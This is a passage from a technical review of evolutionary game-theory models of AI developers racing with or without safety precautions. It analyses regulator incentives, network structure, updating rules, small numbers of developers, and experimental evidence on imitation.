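| 0.1 | 66%, 50% | 57%, 53% |
| 1 | 62%, 50% | 70%, 40% |
| 10 | 50%, 50% | 67%, 34% |

With weak selection, frequent random trials pull both shares towards a half. As selection strengthens, the mixture approaches the centre of the loops, while the rare-mutation result moves away from it. In populations of 100, the shares would keep fluctuating randomly by about 15 percentage points around the values in the last column.

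### Repairing the approximation

Veller and Hayward (2015), in *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games*, proved that the rare-mutation method gives the correct long-run shares for several populations as mutation rates approach zero. For three populations of 100 with two strategies each, the method replaces more than a million possible mixtures with eight states in which all members of a population use the same strategy.

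It is less certain how rare mutation must be. For $I$ populations of $N$ members each, Veller and Hayward suggest as a rough guide that $\mu$ should be below about $0.05/(IN^2)$, if a 5 per cent chance of a second mutation during a takeover is acceptable. For 100 developers and 100 regulators, that is 0.0000025. They think most games would allow a higher rate, but that matching pennies may be an exception, because each population may keep the other mixed for a long time. For that game, they expect a bound that shrinks exponentially with population size to be enough.

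That bound is probably much stricter than the inspection game needs. When nobody experiments, the game's loops do not pull the populations inwards, so chance should eventually leave all members of one population using the same strategy. The number of revisions per member this takes should grow roughly in proportion to the population's size, rather than exponentially as in a coexistence game.

The populations may also experiment at different rates. This leaves the long-run shares unchanged in one of Veller and Hayward's examples, a coordination game between men and women, but it changes them in the inspection game. There the industry cycles through the four states in one direction, and it leaves each state only when one particular population experiments. If developers experiment ten times as often as regulators, the approximation still has developers safe 66 per cent of the time at $\beta=0.1$,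 but regulators enforce 63 per cent of the time instead of 50.

*Stochastic Dynamics through Hierarchically Embedded Markov Chains*, by Vítor Vasconcelos and colleagues (2017), describes a reduced chain that can include selected mixed states as well as the uniform ones. This method suits a slow race with strong selection, where the industry can stay near 84 safe developers in 100 for a very long time. It is less obviously suited to the inspection game without mutation, because no mixture on a loop lasts longer than its neighbours.

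For models this small, the best fix may be to drop the approximation. The inspection game with 100 developers and 100 regulators has 10,201 states, and an ordinary computer can calculate the long-run share of time spent in each. Solving the full three-population model is also feasible, despite its million states, because each state leads directly to only a few others. The approximation is much harder to avoid when there are many strategies.

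### Incentives that keep regulators working

The method of calculation affects the choice between heavier fines and larger rewards for regulators. Under replicator dynamics, the average shares in the inspection game are

$$\bar y=1-\frac{c_R}{b_{fo}-v},\qquad \bar z=\frac{c_P}{u}.$$

The fine $u$ does not appear in the formula for safety. A heavier fine makes developers more careful at first, but regulators then have fewer offenders to catch and relax until developers are as unsafe as before. A larger reward for regulators does increase safety, because they still find enforcement worthwhile when there are fewer offenders. The table shows the result of doubling the fine or the reward, with $\beta=1$ in the last two columns.

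| Policy | Replicator average: safe, enforcing | Rare mutation: safe, enforcing | Mutation rate 0.05: safe, enforcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 67%, 33% | 62%, 50% | 70%, 40% |
| Fine doubled to 3 | 67%, 17% | 66%, 47% | 78%, 22% |
| Net reward $b_{fo}-v$ doubled to 3 | 83%, 33% | 66%, 53% | 83%, 50% |

Under rare mutation, the two policies appear to improve safety equally, and neither improves it much. Under frequent mutation, the fine has some effect because random strategy changes keep a few regulators enforcing even when enforcement doesn't benefit them, but the reward still does better. The advice to reward regulators for catching unsafe developers therefore still holds, and the rare-mutation approximation understates the reward's value in this example.

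However, the reward's effect is limited because regulators earn it only while there are unsafe developers to catch. To make 95 per cent of developers safe on average, the net reward for each catch would have to be 20 times the cost of enforcement.

Fines do better in models where enforcement is automatic. *Replicator-mutator dynamics for public goods games with institutional incentives* (Balabanova, Duong and Han, 2025) models groups whose members can contribute to a common fund or free-ride, while an institution spends a fixed budget on rewarding contributors, punishing free-riders or both. Without incentives, contributors remain a minority at any mutation rate. With a large enough budget, there is a stable mixture in which they are the majority, and punishment alone produces more contributors than reward alone. More mutation lowers their share in that mixture.

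These results cannot settle the question for AI regulators, because the model has only one population and an institution that always carries out its policy, so no cycle can form. The results also depend on how success is measured. Balabanova and colleagues cite an earlier study that compared incentives by the group's average payoff. It found that when decision errors were common, reward was the best incentive and punishment was best avoided.

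Their equations give up to four possible mixtures, but cases with none, two or four occur only when the equations would push the share of contributors below zero. Heavy punishment makes free-riders' payoffs negative, and the equations multiply copying errors by those payoffs, so an error that should create a contributor removes one instead. A regulator should not draw conclusions from those cases.

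Conditional trust can end the cycle because it makes a regulator's funding depend on enforcing even when all developers are safe. If all users avoid products with idle regulators, a regulator that stops enforcing saves 0.5 but loses 4. Full trust, safety and enforcement then form a strict Nash equilibrium, provided that enforcement costs less than the funding it secures. Bauer and colleagues' results imply that this equilibrium attracts nearby states, with or without a little mutation. With $\beta=1$, a mutation rate of 0.05 and unsafe products as harmful as safe ones are beneficial ($\varepsilon=-1$), about 94 per cent of developers stay safe, compared with 70 per cent in the inspection game. At $\beta=0.1$, mutation outweighs the incentives and only about 55 per cent are safe.

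The outcome also depends on the starting point, because at $\beta=1$ the same model has another stable mixture, in which about 7 per cent of users adopt AI products and 10 per cent of developers are safe. Helping users to identify good regulators may therefore fail where hardly anyone uses the products yet.

A more serious objection is that Alalawi and colleagues never let users choose among trusting unconditionally, trusting conditionally and not trusting. Users choose between not trusting and only one of the two kinds of trust. If trusting every product is worth $V$ on average, trusting only those with an enforcing regulator is worth $zV$, and not trusting is worth nothing. Conditional trust is therefore never the single best choice, since unconditional trust is at least as good when $V$ is positive and not trusting is at least as good when $V$ is negative. Conditional trust has no advantage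 because the model draws the developer and the regulator independently, so users learn nothing about a particular product from its regulator's reputation.

Once enforcement has made products safe, users would therefore tend to stop checking, much as reciprocators drift towards unconditional cooperation. At the values above, enforcement among safe developers stops being worthwhile when fewer than one user in eight checks. Developers would then drop their precautions, and the cycle could start again. The case for conditional trust is stronger if good regulators do oversee safer products, because checking then helps the user who does it. The case also depends on the cost of checking, which *Trust or Check?* takes into account.

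Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, add commentators, who tell users what to adopt, as a fourth population. Commentators can spend resources investigating developers or regulators, or they can make uninformed recommendations that are sometimes wrong. The paper combines the evolutionary model with one-round games played by two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. It concludes that the media can act as "soft" regulation if good commentary takes few enough resources and is rewarded well enough.

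The payoffs show how this could work without a regulator. When commentators investigate developers and users follow their advice, an unsafe developer sells nothing, while a safe one earns $b_P-c_P$. Let $b_I$ be the reputational gain from a correct recommendation, $c_w$ the loss from a wrong one, $p_w$ the chance that an uninformed recommendation is wrong and $c_I$ the cost of investigating. If a share $x$ of users follow recommendations, investigation pays when

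$$x\,p_w(b_I+c_w)>c_I.$$

Because the model keeps $p_w$ fixed, this condition does not depend on how many developers are unsafe, and commentators have no reason to investigate less when everybody complies. But if nearly all products were safe, a commentator could recommend every one without investigating and would almost never be wrong. Letting $p_w$ fall as safety improves would bring back the inspection problem, with commentators in place of regulators.

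## Networks and the small number of developers

Most of the race models let a hundred developers compete on equal terms, each against all the others. In the real AI industry, some companies compete in many markets and others in only one, and only a handful train the most capable models. Models of uneven competition have led to the optimistic advice that there is less need for rules and that efforts should concentrate on the best-connected developers. That advice depends heavily on how developers compare their earnings. Having only a few developers also makes safety harder to sustain in a fast race.

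### The race on four kinds of network

Cimpeanu and colleagues place developers on a network where a link means that two developers race each other and can copy each other. They keep the payoffs of the 2020 model but use only the safe and unsafe strategies, with a selection strength of 1. They compare four networks:

- a complete network, where 100 developers all race one another;
- a square lattice of 1,024 developers, each with four rivals;
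- a scale-free network of 1,000 developers, in which most have two or three rivals and a few "hubs" have dozens;
- a second scale-free network of the same size with more clustering, meaning that a developer's rivals are often rivals of one another.

Both scale-free networks grow one developer at a time. In the standard version, each newcomer links to two existing developers and favours those that already have many links. In the clustered version, each newcomer picks an existing link at random and connects to the developers at both ends. Developers have four links on average, as on the lattice. Cimpeanu and colleagues generated ten networks of each scale-free type and ran each setting 25 times on each network.

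The lattice hardly changes the outcome. In a fast race, it moves the upper edge of the dilemma zone very slightly in favour of safety, and giving each developer eight neighbours instead of four makes a negligible difference. On scale-free networks, safe development survives over a much wider range of setback probabilities. The part of the dilemma zone that needs rules shrinks but does not disappear, and clustering strengthens the effect. The improvement is greatest at high risk, such as setback probabilities of 0.65 and 0.78, and there is none near the bottom of the zone.

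In slow races, the same networks encourage risk-taking in the range where it would benefit everyone more than safety, so a regulator has less reason to promote risk-taking. They also produce some unsafe development just beyond that range, where safety would be better for everyone.

Cimpeanu and colleagues then make some developers permanently safe, starting with the best connected. In a fast race with a setback probability of 0.5, making the hubs safe sharply increases safety among the rest. Adding developers with a middling number of links helps less, and the effect soon levels off. At a setback probability of 0.1, the model favours unsafe development, and the same intervention reduces it only gradually. In a slow race, one permanently safe developer at the largest hub is usually enough to make all thousand safe, even where they would earn more by taking risks. On the complete network, permanently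 safe developers have very little influence on the others.

These simulations first assign strategies at random, so about half the developers are safe at the start, and after that developers only copy each other. The results therefore show which strategy wins from an even start, but not that a scale-free industry would leave an unsafe state by itself.

### How a hub spreads its strategy

Hubs have an advantage because their payoffs are added up across races. A developer with 40 rivals runs 40 separate races, each with its own prize, and its total payoff determines whether others copy it.

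Suppose one large company races 40 small developers, each of which has no other rival, at a setback probability of 0.6. If the large company is safe and all the small ones are unsafe, it earns 1.8 in each race and each small developer earns 60.5. The large company's 40 races add up to 72, so it has the highest total even though it earns less than its rival in every race. At a selection strength of 1, the small developers will almost certainly copy it, one after another, until all are safe.

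An unsafe company in the same position would make 40 safe developers unsafe just as reliably. Because a hub can spread either behaviour, this example does not yet explain why scale-free networks favour safety.

Competition between hubs explains this. A safe hub that has converted its 40 rivals earns 51 from each, or 2,040 in total, while an unsafe hub that has converted 40 rivals earns 30.6 from each, or 1,224. If the two hubs also race each other, the unsafe one will probably copy the safe one, and its followers will then switch too. Between hubs of equal size, the safe one has the higher total at any setback probability above 0.33, the lower edge of the dilemma zone, so the zone would disappear if contests between equal hubs decided everything.

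Hubs rarely have equal numbers of followers, however. At a setback probability of 0.6, an unsafe hub wins if it has more than about 1.7 times as many followers as the safe one. At 0.4, it needs only 1.1 times as many. This fits the simulations, where the network helps most when the risk is high. The same mechanism explains the slow race at low risk, where a group of unsafe developers earns more than a group of safe ones, so unsafe hubs win.

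### Total earnings or earnings per race

The result changes if developers compare what they earn per race. In the example with 40 small developers, the safe company averages 1.8 and each unsafe rival earns 60.5, so the company drops its precautions. Even if 39 of the small developers start out safe, the company averages 49.8, still less than the 60.5 that the one unsafe developer earns.

Cimpeanu and colleagues also ran the model with each developer's payoff divided by its number of links. Scale-free networks then give almost the same results as the complete network and the lattice. They still slightly improve the outcome in the fast race's dilemma zone, but in part of the slow race where safety would be better, they make the outcome less safe than it is without the network.

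Researchers had found the same weakness in models of cooperation. Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2014), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures*, explain that averaging payoffs instead of adding them only weakens selection when everybody has the same number of neighbours, but can remove the whole advantage for cooperation on uneven networks. They also warn against using the usual comparison of fixation probabilities to judge a strategy on an uneven network, because a newcomer's chances depend on where it appears.

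Masuda, in *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, still added up each player's payoffs but subtracted a fixed amount for every game. The simulations had 5,000 players with eight neighbours on average. Before the deduction, two cooperators earned 1 each, a defector earned a little more against a cooperator, and everybody else earned nothing. Scale-free networks promoted cooperation when the deduction was below 0.24 per game. At 0.3 they helped only when the temptation to defect was modest, and at 1 they had no advantage. With a large deduction, well-connected players took losses in more games than others did, and they began to copy players with few links. Masuda attributes the hubs' earlier success to the number of games they played, not to their strategy.

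The AI race starts far from that threshold, since even two unsafe developers earn 30.6 each at a setback probability of 0.6. Rescaling the race's payoffs to match Masuda's game suggests that hubs would lose their advantage at a cost of around 35 a round. The conversion is rough because a safe developer facing an unsafe one does relatively worse than a cooperator facing a defector in Masuda's game. The model includes no development costs apart from precautions, but training advanced AI systems is expensive, so a cost of about a third of the prize, which is worth 100 a round, is not far-fetched.

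*Impact of interaction style and degree on the evolution of cooperation* argues that well-connected people usually do earn more than others and that averaging removes too much of this advantage, which is a reason to use total payoffs. Large technology companies also earn more than small ones. But a small developer deciding whether to run safety tests needs to know how the tests affect its profits, and a large company's total income mostly reflects how many products it sells. The benefit of scale-free networks requires small developers to overlook the difference between total income and the effect of testing on profits.

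Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest making the network more diverse to resolve the race's tensions. They leave how to do this to later research, but mention changing who interacts with whom or who has access to what information. This advice is weak because it depends on companies copying whichever company has the largest total payoff, and even then a more unequal industry relies more heavily on its largest companies being safe.

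The advice to target hubs is a little stronger, because a rule makes the hub safe in all its races whether or not anybody copies it. The hub's influence on other developers is much less certain. Suppose a regulator makes a company with 40 small rivals permanently safe, and developers compare earnings per race. At a setback probability of 0.6, no unsafe rival has a reason to copy the company, because it can never average more than 51, which is less than an unsafe rival earns. At 0.8, an unsafe rival earns 30.2, and the company earns more than that once 24 of the 40 rivals are safe.

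*Optimal distribution of incentives for public cooperation in heterogeneous interaction environments* studied a cooperation game where players compared average payoffs, and found that the best way to distribute rewards across the network depended on the size of the budget and the returns from cooperating. A regulator therefore cannot assume that the best-connected developers should always receive the largest rewards.

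### The effect of the updating rule

The lattice's failure to help is partly a result of how developers copy. Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006), in *Evolutionary Games on Cycles*, solved the dynamics exactly for players arranged in a ring. They compared three updating rules:

- **Birth-death:** a successful player is chosen, and its strategy replaces that of a random neighbour.
- **Death-birth:** a random player gives up its strategy and adopts one of its neighbours' strategies, favouring the more successful.
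- **Imitation:** a random player does the same, but may also keep its own strategy if that has done well.

Ohtsuki and Nowak's *The Replicator Equation on Graphs* extended the analysis to larger networks where every player has the same number of neighbours. It added the rule used in the race papers, in which a player compares itself with one neighbour. Under weak selection, this rule gives the same results as birth-death updating, and both favour the risk-dominant strategy. The other two rules can favour the strategy that is better for everyone.

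The border between a safe and an unsafe group on a ring shows why. If developers compare themselves with one neighbour, the border moves according to what the two developers beside it earn. Each has one safe and one unsafe rival, so comparing their earnings gives the condition for risk dominance. Under death-birth updating, a developer at the border chooses between the strategies of its two neighbours, one of which is in its own group. A safe developer inside a safe group earns the full 51 from both its races, which gives safety an extra advantage.

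Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, show that a single number, $\sigma$, captures the effect of the network and the updating rule on which of two strategies is more common under weak selection. Safety is more common when

$$\sigma a_{SS}+a_{SU}>a_{US}+\sigma a_{UU}.$$

In a large well-mixed population $\sigma$ is 1. When each of many developers has $k$ rivals, it is $(k+1)/(k-1)$ under death-birth updating and, from Ohtsuki and Nowak's results, $(k+3)/(k+1)$ under imitation. Putting in the payoffs of a fast race and ignoring the small terms gives

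$$p_r>1-\frac{\sigma}{(2+\sigma)\,s}.$$

The table shows this upper boundary of the dilemma zone at a speed advantage of 1.5.

| Updating rule | Two rivals each | Four rivals each |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with one rival, or birth-death | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Imitation | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Death-birth | 0.60 | 0.70 |

So the lattice could have reduced the need for rules if Cimpeanu and colleagues had used a different updating rule. The formulas assume weak selection, but Ohtsuki and Nowak's condition for strong selection on a ring with death-birth updating also puts the boundary close to 0.6. Their results for larger networks use an approximation that is inexact in general, but *Games on graphs* reports that later exact methods gave the same answers for cooperation.

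An uneven distribution of links does not automatically add to this benefit. Nowak and colleagues describe a star, in which one player is linked to all the others, who are linked only to that player. Under weak selection and death-birth updating, $\sigma$ is exactly 1 for a star of any size, no better than for a well-mixed population. A lattice, which has no hub, does better under the same rule.

The same network can have opposite effects under different updating rules. Hindersin and Traulsen (2015), in *Most Undirected Random Graphs Are Amplifiers of Selection for Birth-Death Dynamics*, studied newcomers with a fixed advantage or disadvantage. Almost all random networks made advantageous newcomers more likely to take over and disadvantageous ones less likely under birth-death updating, but almost all of the same networks did the reverse under death-birth updating.

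It is unclear which rule describes AI developers best. The race papers' rule resembles a company watching its main competitor, while death-birth updating is closer to a company that abandons a failed approach and surveys all its competitors before choosing another. If players work out which strategy gives the highest payoff instead of copying, hubs may reduce cooperation. *Clustering in Large Networks Does Not Promote Upstream Reciprocity*, which models people who pass on favours to others, found less cooperation on scale-free networks than on networks with evenly spread connections.

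### Experiments with people on networks

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues tested the prediction about hubs in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012). They had 1,229 people play a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours, some on a lattice and the rest on an uneven network. Cooperation reached about the same level on both networks and was no higher than in earlier experiments with small or unstructured groups.

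The hubs had no effect because players largely ignored what their neighbours earned, so a hub's large total payoff did not lead them to copy its strategy. Players were instead more likely to cooperate if many of their neighbours had just cooperated, especially if they had just cooperated themselves.

Rand and colleagues obtained a more favourable result in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (2014). They tested a prediction from death-birth updating that cooperation can succeed when the benefit it gives a neighbour, divided by its cost, is larger than the number of neighbours. Cooperation remained stable in groups that met this condition and declined in those that did not. It also declined when neighbours were reshuffled every round.

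The two experiments are compatible, because Rand and colleagues found that a fixed network can help when people have few neighbours and cooperation is very productive, and neither condition requires hubs. When the same theory is applied to the fast race with a setback probability of 0.7, death-birth updating favours safety only if developers have at most four rivals each, and at 0.6 only if they have two. Neither experiment involved companies or an AI race, but together they give more support to small, stable groups of competitors than to making the industry more unequal.

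### When only a few developers copy one another

A scale-free network is unlikely to describe frontier AI developers well, because there are so few of them. Their number depends on how far behind the leader a company can be and still count, but any reasonable total is much closer to five or ten than to a hundred or a thousand. If they all compete in the same market, every company is linked to every other.

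The small number of developers affects which strategy leads. With $Z$ developers, Antal and colleagues' condition for two strategies gives encounters between developers of the same kind a weight of $Z-2$ and all others a weight of $Z$. This difference is negligible among a hundred developers but not among five.

In a fast race, measured in units of $B/W$, two safe developers earn $\frac12$ each, and a safe developer earns next to nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer earns $(1-p_r)s$ against a safe rival and half as much against an unsafe one. The condition becomes

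$$\frac{Z-2}{2}>(1-p_r)\,s\left(Z+\frac{Z-2}{2}\right),$$

which rearranges to

$$p_r>1-\frac{Z-2}{s\,(3Z-2)}.$$

For a very large population, the boundary is $1-1/(3s)$. The table gives it at a speed advantage of 1.5. The last column shows when a single unsafe developer earns more than its safe rivals, using the full payoffs of the example race.

| Developers | Safety leads above | One unsafe developer is ahead of its safe rivals below |
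|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

The dilemma zone grows because developers copy each other based on relative success. In a small group, a developer can get ahead by harming its rivals even if it also harms itself, which biologists call spite.

With a setback probability of 0.8, three safe developers earn 51 each. If one drops its precautions, its payoff falls to 30.2. But its two rivals now each have one race against an unsafe developer, so their average payoffs fall further, to 26.4 each. Despite its loss, the unsafe developer now has the highest payoff, so the others tend to copy it. Once a second developer does, the two unsafe developers each average 22.8 and the last safe one earns 1.8. When all three are unsafe, they earn 15.3 each.

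With a hundred developers, the same switch would hardly affect the others. The 99 safe developers would still average 50.5, and the unsafe one, with 30.2, would appear to be doing worse. A developer that considered only how switching would change its own payoff would stay safe in both cases.

At a setback probability of 0.8 and a selection strength of 0.1, reducing the number of developers from a hundred to five changes the long-run odds from 160 trillion to one in favour of safety to almost six to one against it.

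An unsafe state is easier to leave when there are few developers. One safe newcomer among five developers has about a 1 in 39 chance of converting the others, compared with 1 in 13 trillion among a hundred. But an unsafe newcomer has about a 1 in 7 chance of taking over a safe group of five. A small industry is therefore less likely to be stuck in an unsafe state for thousands of years, but it is also less likely to stay safe once it is safe.

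This weakens the case for influencing a few developers and leaving the rest to follow. With a hundred developers at a setback probability of 0.8, copying favours safety once 41 are safe. With five developers, three of them safe, the safe ones have an average payoff of 26.4 and the unsafe ones 26.5. Copying then favours safety only once four of the five are safe, so a regulator would have to reach nearly all of them.

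In a slow race, having few developers makes caution more likely instead. At a setback probability of 0.1 and a detection probability of 0.5, a large industry would tend towards a mixture with about 83 per cent safe developers. In a group of five, a single unsafe developer earns 1.09 while its four safe rivals average 1.20, because each rival sometimes has the market to itself when outsiders catch the unsafe one. The group therefore tends towards full safety, although each developer would earn more, about 1.36, if all five took the risk.

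### More contestants in the same race

In the models so far, developers race in pairs, even when there are only five of them. Putting more developers in each race is a separate change and has a stronger effect. It raises the upper edge of the dilemma zone in fast races, and Han and colleagues found that it also widens the zone in slow races.

In a fast race with $N$ contestants, safe developers receive a share of the prize only if all $N$ are safe. Each then gets $1/N$ of it. Unsafe developers share the prize among themselves, so an unsafe developer receives all of it if the others are safe, half if one other is unsafe, and so on down to $1/N$. Comparing the sums over all possible groups, safety spreads in a large population when

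$$\frac1N>(1-p_r)\,s\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1N\right).$$

This is the boundary $1-1/(NH_Ns)$ from the first section, or 0.94 for five contestants at a speed advantage of 1.5.

The number of developers affects the slow race for another reason. Han and colleagues keep the market income of each round fixed, while every safe developer pays for its own precautions. With an income of 6 a round, precautions costing 1 and a detection probability of 0.5, two developers always earn more if both are safe. Five developers earn more from universal safety only if the setback probability is above 0.67. Under the model, encouraging risk-taking is therefore the better policy more often as the number of developers grows. The case for that policy would weaken if additional developers brought in new customers.

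Han and colleagues' boundary of 0.94 assumes that each race draws five contestants from a much larger population. At the frontier, those five may be the whole population. In that case, unsafe developers take the entire prize whenever both kinds are present. A safe developer wins a share only when all five are safe, which leaves no unsafe developer to compare it with.

| Developers who copy one another | Contestants in each race | Safety leads above |
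|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.85 |
| very many | 5 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.995 |

The last figure includes the small terms in the payoffs. Without them, unsafe development would lead at any setback probability below 1. On these assumptions, the compliance zone, where rules are redundant according to the 2020 model, almost disappears when a few developers compete in a single winner-takes-all race.

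The model assumes that when an unsafe winner suffers a setback, the prize is lost and the safe developers who were still working get nothing. That is reasonable if the setback is a disaster that closes the whole field, but if it is a failed product, a safe rival could finish the work and collect the prize. For a large population racing in pairs, allowing this would by itself lower the upper boundary from 0.78 to about 0.54. With five developers in a single race, a lone unsafe developer would fall behind its four safe rivals once the setback probability exceeded about 0.86, whereas in the original model it stays ahead however high the risk. The need for rules among a few frontier developers therefore depends partly on what happens to the prize after a failure.

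## Whether developers learn by imitation

In a small group of developers, unsafe development can spread by imitation even when it lowers the adopter's payoff, because it lowers rivals' payoffs more. The race models' forecasts for such a group therefore depend on whether companies copy whoever earns more. Laboratory markets and games provide some evidence that people do this, but participants also try out other strategies far more often than the models usually assume.

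### When developers choose what pays them best

Many economic models use noisy best response instead of imitation. A developer looks at what its rivals are doing and works out what it would earn by being safe ($\pi_S$) and by being unsafe ($\pi_U$). It then chooses safety with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\pi_S-\pi_U)}}.$$

This formula has the same form as the imitation rule, but an imitator compares its own payoff with a rival's, while a best responder compares the payoffs it could get from each of two strategies. A best responder still sometimes picks the worse strategy, mostly when the difference is small, so the model needs no separate mutation rate.

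Among a hundred developers, imitation and best response both favour the risk-dominant strategy, because one developer's switch barely affects what the others earn. With five developers, the two rules can give opposite forecasts. In the fast race with a setback probability of 0.8, the finite-population condition for imitation favours unsafe development, because $3\times51+5\times1.8=162$ for safety is less than $5\times30.24+3\times15.3=197.1$ for unsafe development. Best response favours safety for any number of developers, because $51+1.8=52.8$ for safety is more than $30.24+15.3=45.5$ for unsafe development.

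The table shows why the forecasts differ.

| Safe developers among five | A safe one earns | An unsafe one earns | The unsafe one would earn by becoming safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 19.0 | 14.1 |
| 2 | 14.1 | 22.8 | 26.4 |
| 3 | 26.4 | 26.5 | 38.7 |
| 4 | 38.7 | 30.2 | 51.0 |

When three of the five developers are safe, an unsafe developer earns slightly more than its safe rivals, so it has no reason to copy them. But it would earn 38.7 instead of 26.5 if it became safe. Imitators miss this gain because they don't consider how switching would change their own payoff.

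At a selection strength of 0.1, best response makes all five developers safe about six times as often as it makes all five unsafe. Imitation with rare mutation makes all five unsafe almost six times as often as it makes all five safe. The gap is wider with two developers. Imitation then favours safety only when the probability of a setback is above 0.99, while the threshold for best response stays at 0.77.

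The choice of rule also matters when all five developers compete in a single race. Under imitation, safety leads only above a setback probability of 0.995. For best response, the calculation adds up a developer's gain from being safe when zero, one, two, three and four rivals are safe. Ignoring the small terms, that sum is positive above a setback probability of 0.94, so a narrow compliance zone remains.

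Best response can also move an industry out of an unsafe state much faster. Suppose a hundred developers start unsafe, with a setback probability of 0.8 and a selection strength of 0.1. Half of them would be safe after about four revisions each under best response, compared with about 700,000 each under imitation with a mutation rate of 0.05. At this selection strength, a best responder among unsafe rivals still picks safety about one time in five, although it loses 13.5 a round by doing so. Enough developers therefore try safety at the same time to make it worthwhile for the rest. This escape depends on noisy decisions, and in a large population the unsafe state becomes stable once the selection strength exceeds about 0.2.

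Best response requires more knowledge than imitation, because a developer has to estimate what it would earn from a strategy it is not using, allowing for the chance of a setback. An imitator only has to see how its rivals are doing.

### Copying in markets with few sellers

Economists found the same divide in oligopolies, which are markets with a few large sellers. Vega Redondo (1996) studied firms that tend to copy the output of successful firms and occasionally experiment with other amounts. In the long run, they all produce as much as firms in a perfectly competitive market, and their profits from extra output disappear.

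Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2013) explain why in *From Imitation to Collusion*. Every firm sells at the same price, so as long as the price is above the cost of producing a unit, the firm that produces the most earns the most. The others copy its output, which lowers the price for everyone. In their own experiment, each unit costs 10 to produce, the price is 120 divided by total output, and each firm also receives a fixed income of 10. The main outcomes with two firms are as follows.

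| What the two firms do | Output of each | Price | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise their joint profit | 0.1 | 600 | 69 |
| Each choose the best response to the other | 3 | 20 | 40 |
| Copy the more profitable firm | 6 | 10 | 10 |

Suppose both firms produce 3 and one raises its output to 6. The price falls to 13.33, so the larger firm's profit drops from 40 to 30 and the smaller firm's drops from 40 to 20. A best responder would reverse the increase. An imitator copies the larger firm because it earns more, and both firms' profits fall to 10. An unsafe developer in a small race gains relative to its rivals in the same way, by hurting them more than itself.

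Schipper (2004), in *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, extended the oligopoly result to other games, including games about shared resources and contests in which players spend resources to win a prize. The theorem concerns games where a more aggressive player's lead over the others does not grow as the group becomes more aggressive. The fast race with five developers and a setback probability of 0.8 is not such a game, because an unsafe developer falls behind its rivals when it is the only unsafe one and gets ahead only when others are unsafe too. The oligopoly result therefore illustrates the danger of copying in a small race but does not prove that unsafe development must win there.

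Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010), in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior*, showed that in theory the slightest difference in costs between firms overturns the prediction that imitation leads to the competitive outcome. Instead, every outcome in which all firms produce the same amount occurs some of the time in the long run. But when they ran the market in a laboratory, the competitive outcome still predicted behaviour well. AI developers certainly differ in their costs, and this experiment suggests that such differences need not stop harmful copying.

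Most laboratory markets of this kind lasted about 50 periods. To see what happens later, Friedman and colleagues ran theirs for 1,200 periods of four seconds each, with participants in groups of two or three. Participants did not know how profits depended on output, but after each period they saw everybody's output and profit. For the first 50 periods they competed as fiercely as the theory of imitation predicts. Output then began to fall. It had often reached the best-response level after about 100 periods, and it kept falling until pairs were close to the joint maximum.

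Participants had stopped copying the most profitable firm but had not learned to choose best responses. In the models that best fitted their later behaviour, players matched the others' output, continued changes that had raised their own profit and reversed changes that had lowered it. This combination made cooperation possible, because the others soon matched a player who produced more, which removed the advantage, and also matched a player who cut back.

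This is moderately encouraging for AI developers. If companies can see one another's precautions and adjust their own many times, they may learn to stop a race that hurts them all. But a company that revised its approach once a month would need more than eight years to make 100 revisions, and a fast race may be over by then. Participants in the oligopoly experiment also received a new payoff each period, whereas developers who receive almost all their reward from one final prize get very little feedback along the way.

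### How people revise their choices in games

The most direct measurements of how people copy come from experiments in which participants play a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, put 400 students in groups of 16. In 15 of the 25 groups, each student had the same four neighbours for 25 rounds. After each round, students saw what their neighbours had chosen and earned.

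At the start, 62 per cent of choices were consistent with copying the neighbour who had earned most. The remaining share fell by about 4 per cent of its value each round, from 38 per cent to about 15 per cent at the end. Students were more likely to switch when a neighbour using the other strategy had earned more, as the Fermi rule assumes. Traulsen and colleagues estimated a selection strength of 1.2, which, with payoffs in euros, means a student would copy somebody who earned 40 cents more with probability 0.62.

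Experimentation was much more common than evolutionary models usually assume. Even when all four neighbours had made the same choice as the student, leaving no different choice to copy, cooperators switched to defection 28 per cent of the time and defectors switched to cooperation 25 per cent of the time. The figure for cooperators comes from only 45 such situations, compared with 1,400 for defectors. In a race with two strategies, half of all random trials land on the strategy a developer already uses, so switching a quarter of the time corresponds to a mutation rate of about a half.

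At such a rate, the race model's forecasts are much less extreme. With a selection strength of 0.1, a large industry would settle at about 57 per cent safe when the setback probability is 0.8 and about 38 per cent safe when it is 0.7, whatever its starting mix. Under rare mutation, the same change in risk moves the long-run forecast from almost all safe to almost all unsafe.

Companies probably experiment less than students who decide within seconds and risk a few cents. But when Traulsen and colleagues simulated the students' game, they had to assume that about three-quarters of revisions were random at first and about 30 per cent in the last round. With so much randomness, it made almost no difference whether students kept the same neighbours.

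Copying is easy to overestimate in such experiments. In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) found that about 75 per cent of choices matched what the most successful neighbour had done. But defection almost always earned most, so players who defected for other reasons also appeared to be copying. In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010) simulated players who always copied their most successful neighbour. Cooperation either vanished or became nearly universal in the simulations, whereas real players cooperated at an intermediate level.

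Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, designed a cleaner test. They had 144 people play 50 rounds with four neighbours each. Eighty could see what their neighbours earned, while the other 64 saw only their neighbours' choices. If people copy their more successful neighbours, hiding the earnings should change how they switch between choices.

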